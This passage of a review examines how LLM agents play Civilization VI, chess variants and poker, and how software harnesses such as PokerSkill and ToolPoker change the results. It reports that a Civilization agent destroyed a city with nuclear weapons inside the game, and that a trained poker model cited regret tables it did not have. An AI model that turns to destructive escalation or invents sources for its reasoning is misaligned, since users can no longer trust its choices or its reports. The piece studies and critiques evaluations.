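A player can also stick to a sensible plan while missing the event that should change it. *I Gave an AI a Civilization to Run. It Built a Nuke* (Wilkinson, 2026) describes a single game of Civilization VI, in which players build an empire and can win in six ways, including through science, culture, religion or diplomacy. By the middle of the game, the AI agent had a strong trade network, alliances on every border and a diplomatic victory within reach. But French culture had been spreading through every city on the map for about a hundred turns, and when the agent finally recognised the threat, it found no peaceful way to stop it. On turn 305 it destroyed Toulouse with nuclear weapons. France still won, by a different route from the one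 the agent was trying to block.

The agent missed France's progress because it had never checked, not because it forgot. A human player sees the map, notifications and scores all the time, whereas this agent received information only when it called the right tool. Wilkinson calls the resulting blindness the sensorium effect. In another game, the agent played as India and built up its science while France spread Catholicism for 76 turns. The agent had a tool for tracking religion and standing instructions to use it.

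Two striking games are not enough to show how common the problem is. In September, Andrews and colleagues, including Wilkinson, published aggregate results from 23 full games that Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 played against the game's built-in opponents. The models won three. All of them received the same written guidance to check every 20 turns how close each player was to winning, but they checked only every 30 to 75 turns.

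In all 20 defeats, a check would have revealed the winning rival at least 20 turns before the end. In eight of those games, the agents made no check during the last 20 turns.

| Model | Defeats | No check in the last 20 turns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 8 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 | 0 |

In the other 12 defeats the agents did check and lost all the same, so checking more often might not have saved many games.

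There is also no sign in the figures that the agents became more careless as the game went on. If an agent checks at regular intervals of 30 to 75 turns, a 20-turn stretch has between a 27% and a 67% chance of containing a check. The last 20 turns actually contained one 60% of the time. Andrews and colleagues likewise found that the share of tool calls used for monitoring did not rise towards the end. The agents seem to have checked too rarely throughout the game, including when checking mattered most.

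Andrews and colleagues also measured whether agents carried out their plans. Each turn, the agent wrote a diary entry that included concrete plans for the next five to ten turns. Claude Haiku 4.5 extracted 142 of these plans from 13 games and judged whether the agent had carried them out, giving half credit for partial completion. A human labelled 100 of the plans and agreed with Haiku 92% of the time. Depending on the model, agents scored between 48.2% and 65.8% for carrying out plans within ten turns. The plans they failed to carry out included founding a second city and checking victory progress.

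Most of these plans remained unfulfilled even with more time. The score across all commitments rose from 40.8% after five turns to 57.7% after ten, but only to 63.4% after twenty. Agents may have had good reason to abandon some plans. Cancelling a new city because an army has appeared on the site is sensible, for example, but this measure counts it as a failure. To test whether plans change for a reason, a judge would also have to look for an event, or a later diary entry, that explains the change.

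### Do errors rise with the turn number?

Joshi also measured Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's errors by turn in the chess variant with a hidden royal piece. A reply counted as well-formed only if both the move and the stated probabilities were valid. As a control, the same model played ordinary chess against the same opponent with the same reply format.

| The model's own moves | Illegal attempts, hidden royal piece | Well-formed replies, hidden royal piece | Well-formed replies, ordinary chess |
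|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 25 | 1.2% | 85.6% | 85.8% |
| 26 to 50 | 4.5% | 47.8% | 65.7% |
| 51 onwards | 20.0% | 41.0% | – |

As the games went on, the quality of the model's replies fell by 20 percentage points in ordinary chess and by 38 in chess with the hidden piece. Joshi attributes part of the decline to the growing length of the game and some of the rest to tracking the hidden piece.

The seventeenfold rise in illegal attempts is the least certain part of the result, because the 41.0% in the last row comes from only 39 replies, compared with 538 at the same stage of ordinary chess. Few games with the hidden piece lasted that long, and those that did may have been unusual.

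The average error rate can rise with move number even if it stays constant within each game, because the games that last longer may also be harder. For example, if half of all games are simple, end at move 25 and have an error rate of 1%, while the rest are messy, last until move 60 and have a rate of 5%, the average is 3% up to move 25 and 5% afterwards. If an illegal move ends the game, this can instead make the average fall, because games with higher error rates tend to end sooner.

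This could also affect the middle row, which has 228 replies from the variant and 671 from ordinary chess. Joshi's significance test gives a probability of about two in a million that a gap this large would arise by chance. However, the test treats replies from the same game as independent, so the real uncertainty is greater.

Even with the control, more complicated positions later in the game could also explain the decline in ordinary chess just as well as a longer prompt could. The late retries in Game Arena's chess matches fit either explanation. The prompt contained the current board and the model's own earlier moves, so it grew by only a few characters per turn and stayed far below the limit of the model's context window.

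Joshi also compared the model's replies to isolated positions with its replies in real games, using the same prompt. 89.3% of its replies were well-formed for isolated positions, against 60.9% in real games. For a second model, the figures were 53.6% and 12.4%. These gaps would measure the effect of playing a long game only if the isolated positions were as difficult as those that arose in play.

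A direct test of whether long games cause errors would give the model the same late positions twice, once with the full history of the game and once as the start of a new game with all the necessary facts stated. More errors with the history would point to the length of the game, while equal numbers would point to the positions themselves. Comparing early and late errors only in games that reached move 50 would keep games that ended sooner from skewing the results.

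## Which remedies work, and what do they leave unsolved?

Most remedies move a task from the model to ordinary software. A program can check that a move is legal, identify the model's hand, keep the record of the game or calculate a good move. The main alternative is to train the model to do these tasks better. In poker, software has helped more than training, but the model can still give a program the wrong information or ignore its answer.

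### Rejecting illegal moves

A validator is code that checks each move before it counts and prompts the model for another if the move is illegal. It can greatly affect results where illegal moves forfeit games. Lou and colleagues report that illegal moves caused 78% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses in Kaggle's 2025 chess competition.

Writing a validator by hand for every new game is slow, and the code breaks easily. Lou and colleagues therefore have the language model write its own. The model drafts a function that checks whether a move is legal, then revises it based on the results of running it. During play, a loop calls the model and rejects any move that fails the check.

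Like a legal-move list, a validator prevents illegal moves without showing that the model understands the position. In Kriegspiel, the validator would also have to use only what the player can see, or its rejections would reveal the opponent's hidden pieces.

### Keeping the record in code

External memory is the obvious remedy for forgetting, but its accuracy depends on whether the model or code writes it. Private notes helped models keep a secret word in Hangman, but models playing Hanabi made new mistakes when they updated their notes. Computing the record in code from the game engine's log avoids such mistakes. In poker, for example, code can summarize the betting so far as "we bet the flop, the opponent called, and both players checked the turn".

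This works for events that the engine records in a definite form, such as bets, clues and votes. It is much harder for the hints and half-promises in a game like Werewolf, where Gao and colleagues had to set each event's weight by hand.

### How PokerSkill guides a decision

PokerSkill, which Li and colleagues published in May 2026, combines several remedies for two-player no-limit hold'em. At each decision it works in four steps:

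1. Code classifies the situation. It has 23 classes of hand and about 60 betting patterns, and it also labels the shared cards, for example as likely or unlikely to produce flushes and straights.
2. The code retrieves matching advice from a library written by experienced poker players among the authors. Before the flop this is a table of how often to raise, call or fold each hand. Later it consists of general principles and the passages that fit the current hand, board and betting.
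3. The code narrows the legal moves to a few reasonable ones.
4. The model chooses an action and an amount, and a validator checks them. If the reply fails the check, the software plays the most cautious of the remaining options.

The third step relies on two "budgets", one for attacking (betting and raising) and one for defending (calling). Each starts at a value that depends on the hand and shrinks with every bet:

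remaining budget = starting budget − sum of the weights of earlier bets.

The attack and defence budgets are meant to stop a model from making a series of bets that each look reasonable but together risk too much on a medium hand. For example, a player might have paired the highest card on the board and hold the best possible side card, in a pot with one raise before the flop. The attack budget is then 3 and the defence budget 4, or half a point less if the board contains a pair. A bet of three quarters of the pot has a weight of 1, so two such bets reduce the attack budget from 3 to 1.

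Li and colleagues print the prompts and replies for one hand, in which GPT-5.5 held the five and four of clubs. Amounts are in big blinds.

| Decision | Label from the code | Options from the code | GPT-5.5's move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flop: 7s6hJc | Strong draw | Bet a quarter of the pot | Bet 5 into 18 |
| Turn: 6c | Strong draw | Check | Checked |
| River: 9h | Trash | Large bluff, small bet or check | Bet 21 into 28 |

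The model had a real choice between actions only on the river. The prompt also told it to trust the label over its own quick judgement of the hand. We can't tell from one hand how often the code leaves only one option, but in this hand the model contributed little beyond the river bluff and the exact bet sizes.

### How much did it help?

In matches against GTO Wizard's program, GPT-5.5 lost 13.2 and 5.7 big blinds per 100 hands (bb/100), and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 20.4 and 8.0. These figures are luck-adjusted. Li and colleagues report them in thousandths of a big blind per hand, which are divided by ten here to give bb/100.

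| Player | Plain prompt, bb/100 | With PokerSkill, bb/100 | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest reasoning | −13.2 ± 2.5 | −5.7 ± 2.1 | 7.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 ± 4.4 | −8.0 ± 2.9 | 12.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −17.0 ± 2.8 | −8.7 ± 6.4 | 8.3 |
| PokerSkill's rules with no model | – | −13.2 ± 1.9 | – |

The results table gives the ranges as one standard error, but an appendix describes all the paper's intervals as 95% confidence intervals. The table's description fits the Opus 4.6 baseline, which comes from Provost and colleagues. Their detailed results give 4.4 as one standard deviation of the score. If the ranges are standard errors, the improvements for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 are each a little over two standard errors, so they are probably real, but their size is uncertain. The improvement for Opus 4.7 is only about 1.2 standard errors and could easily be due to chance.

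PokerSkill roughly halved the losses, but no model broke even. Li and colleagues also point out that all three models did better than Slumbot, which lost 19.4 bb/100. That comparison is weak evidence for PokerSkill, because GPT-5.5 with a plain prompt and the rules without a model also lost less than Slumbot.

### Correct description or expert strategy?

Li and colleagues illustrate the need for a computed description with the hand in which Opus 4.6 held three fours but wrote that it had an unpaired king and queen. Its cards were the four of hearts and the seven of spades, and the five shared cards were 5h4c3h4s3s. Together these make a full house, which is stronger than three fours. The model's description lists only four shared cards, so it may have made the mistake on the turn, when it did have three fours.

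PokerSkill's prompt would have included the class of that hand. Li and colleagues also found three kinds of error in hands where PokerSkill lost heavily, and misreading was not one of them. However, they don't report how many hands were misread with or without PokerSkill.

The paper's only ablation (a test with a component removed) drops the language model, so the software always plays the first option on its list. It then loses 13.2 bb/100, the same as GPT-5.5 with a plain prompt. GPT-5.5 and the software together lose 7.5 bb/100 less than either alone. The difference from the software alone is about 2.7 standard errors, so GPT-5.5 does seem to add something. For Opus 4.6 the difference is 1.5 standard errors and for Opus 4.7 only 0.7, so it is unclear whether those models improved on the software at all.

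Always playing the first option is also a crude way to use the rules. In the printed hand, it would have produced the same three actions GPT-5.5 chose, because the large bluff came first on the river list. A program that chose more cleverly among the options might lose less than 13.2, which would shrink the model's apparent contribution.

This ablation can't separate description from strategy, because the rules contain both. A rough calculation suggests that correcting misread cards explains only a small part of the gain. If GPT-5.5 misread 2% of its hands, as GPT-5.3 did, and PokerSkill's whole improvement came from correcting those hands, each misreading would have cost

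0.075 / 0.02 = 3.75 big blinds

on average. That is nearly six times what a player loses per hand by always folding, and most of the known misreadings only confuse suited and unsuited cards. The advice and the narrowed choices probably did most of the work.

However, the code's description covers more than the cards, and some of its labels contain strategic judgement. "Strong draw", for example, describes both what the model holds and how much the hand is worth. A proper test would add the parts one at a time, starting with the exact hand and betting record in neutral words, then the strategic labels and advice, and finally the restricted options.

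The remaining errors were mostly strategic. The model sometimes chose a poor bet size when betting was right. Some hands fell near the border between two classes and received advice that did not quite fit. The budgets account for earlier bets but not future ones, so a model could bet the flop and the turn and then face a river raise with too little budget left to continue.

### Do models do what they argue for?

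*How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (Lin, Dai and colleagues, ICLR 2026) studied the reasoning behind poker moves as well as the results. It used Leduc poker and limit hold'em, in which bet sizes are fixed. GPT-4.1-mini scored 20 samples of each model's reasoning from 0 to 2.

For factual accuracy, the judge received the correct odds and likely hands from a calculator and gave 0 for major errors, 1 for minor ones and 2 for none. For consistency, it gave 0 if the reasoning clearly pointed to a different action, 1 if the reasoning was mixed and 2 if it fully supported the move.

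| Model | Accuracy, Leduc | Consistency, Leduc | Accuracy, hold'em | Consistency, hold'em |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.18 | 1.53 | 0.30 | 1.60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.86 | 1.68 | 0.87 | 1.70 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.23 | 1.78 | 1.52 | 1.85 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 1.73 | 1.87 | 1.61 | 1.87 |
| o4-mini | 1.56 | 1.85 | 1.65 | 1.88 |

Accuracy varied far more than consistency. The weakest model got most of its facts wrong but usually made the move it had argued for. A consistency score of 1.85 means that 7.5% to 15% of the samples had a problem, depending on whether the judge gave them 0 or 1, or two to three cases in a set of 20.

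The scores are also only as reliable as the judge, which was one of the models under test. To check the judge, Lin and colleagues had GPT-5 help write 20 professional-style explanations, all of which received full marks. This shows that the judge gives good reasoning high marks, but not whether it would mark down bad reasoning.

The paper's main example of the "knowing-doing gap" is a hand in which Qwen2.5-3B supposedly argued for a fold and then raised, but the printed transcript shows the model arguing for a raise and then raising. Its mistake was to call its cards, a two and a ten of different suits, a "suited connector" (two neighbouring cards of one suit).

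A second transcript does contain a mismatch between reasoning and move. GPT-4o, holding a king and a ten, wrote that the hand was too weak to continue and that folding would save chips. It then concluded that the best decision was to call, but answered "fold". The move contradicts the conclusion but agrees with most of the argument before it, so the problem is as much muddled reasoning as a failure to act on it. The prompts may have added to the confusion, since both stated that each player receives exactly one private card and then listed two.

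### Training with and without a solver

Lin and colleagues first tried to improve Qwen2.5-7B by training alone. They trained it on about 5,000 expert-style explanations, then rewarded it for moves rated highly by a solver, a program that computes an approximate equilibrium strategy.

Their second system, ToolPoker, lets the model consult a solver during play. The model writes a query with the cards, pot and legal actions, and gets back the solver's action, the chances of winning and the likely hands in a single reply. The model first learned from examples of these queries, then trained on 400,000 positions from the two games. It earned 1 point for matching the solver's action and lost 1 otherwise. It also earned smaller rewards for using the right format and for writing queries that ran.

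The table shows results for Leduc. Chips are totals over 100 games against CFR+, an equilibrium program. "Style" is the judge's score for reasoning from game theory instead of rules of thumb.

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Chips | Style | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | −68.5 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.68 |
| Trained, no solver | −34.0 | 1.93 | 1.06 | 1.86 |
| ToolPoker | −3.0 | 1.96 | 1.95 | 1.91 |
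| ToolPoker without the reward for matching the solver | −54.5 | 1.89 | 1.08 | 1.45 |

Training without a solver halved the losses and made the model sound like a professional, but hardly improved its factual accuracy. In one published example, the trained model had a queen, the shared card was a king, and it could fold, check or raise. It wrote that the equilibrium strategy was to call with probability 1.0, cited "regret tables" that it did not have, and chose to call, which was illegal. The instructions for producing its training examples asked for specific probabilities and regret values. The model apparently learned to include such figures even when it had no source for them.

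Access to a solver was not enough either. In the last row, the model could still consult the solver but got no reward for matching its action, and it lost almost as heavily as the untrained model. This is the study's clearest evidence that a model can have a good answer available and fail to use it.

A player that copies an equilibrium solver should roughly break even against an equilibrium program, so ToolPoker's near-tie with CFR+ is not very surprising. The solver also explains the high accuracy score, because its reply contains the kind of figures the judge checks. In limit hold'em, the untrained model lost 101 chips to a comparable program, while ToolPoker lost 5. Lin and colleagues give no uncertainty for any of these totals, and 100 games is a small sample, but luck alone is unlikely to explain differences this large.

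The paper reports two kinds of remaining error but gives no rates for either. Sometimes the model gave the solver incorrect cards or other incorrect details, and sometimes it received the right action from the solver but played a different one. A printed training example has similar flaws. Its text says each player has put 10 chips in the pot, but the query says 6. The final answer is to call, although the query lists only raising, folding and checking as legal. If many examples were like this, the training taught the model some of these errors. Having the game engine fill in the query would remove the first kind of error.

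A simpler tool calculates only equity, the chance of winning if both players show their cards. It can deal the unknown cards at random thousands of times and average the results. *CEO-Poker*, an undergraduate thesis (Li, 2026), combined such estimates with language models and a model of the opponent. The system did not beat Slumbot, but a version with the equity estimates won considerably more than Slumbot did against opponents who strayed far from equilibrium. Because the system combined several components, that result does not show how much the equity estimates contributed. The calculator also leaves the hardest part of the inference undone, because equity against random cards ignores what the opponent's bets reveal.

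### What does a score with software help measure?

Provost and colleagues gave their models no calculators or other tools because they wanted to test the models' own reasoning. Lou and colleagues use a common definition of an agent as a language model plus its harness, which implies testing the two together. The same model can score very differently under the two approaches.

The practical argument for including the software is that anyone who uses a model for a serious task can give it a validator, a database or a calculator, so a test that forbids these tools may measure a weakness that never matters in use. For example, if code always reads the hand, it doesn't matter that the model would misread one hand in fifty.

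The objection is that the code may now be doing what the test is meant to measure. If software names the hand, summarises the betting and leaves one option, a good result is no evidence that the model can track the game. In Lou and colleagues' most extreme design, the model writes a program in advance, and the program then chooses every move without calling the model again. Good play would show that the model can write a strong program, but not that it can follow a game as it unfolds.

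Much of this disagreement disappears if a study reports results both with and without the software. GPT-5.5's loss of 13.2 bb/100 on its own measures the model, its loss of 5.7 with the software measures the whole system, and the difference is how much the software helps that model. The result for the software alone is just as important, because without it a reader might credit the model with skill that came from the software's rules.

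Runs with and without the poker advice have to match in everything else. Li and colleagues' published code has a switch that turns the advice off, so the comparison is easy to repeat. But the default settings use no extended reasoning, while the paper's Claude runs allowed up to 100,000 tokens of it, so a rerun with the defaults would test a much weaker player. Li and colleagues' own comparison for Opus 4.6 is also imperfect, because the plain-prompt result came from Provost and colleagues' harness.

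Even matched scores do not show whether the model still checks the software's output. A researcher could test this by occasionally giving PokerSkill's model a false label, such as "trash" for a full house, alongside the correct cards. If the model folded instead of identifying the conflict, it would be relying on the code rather than tracking the hand itself.
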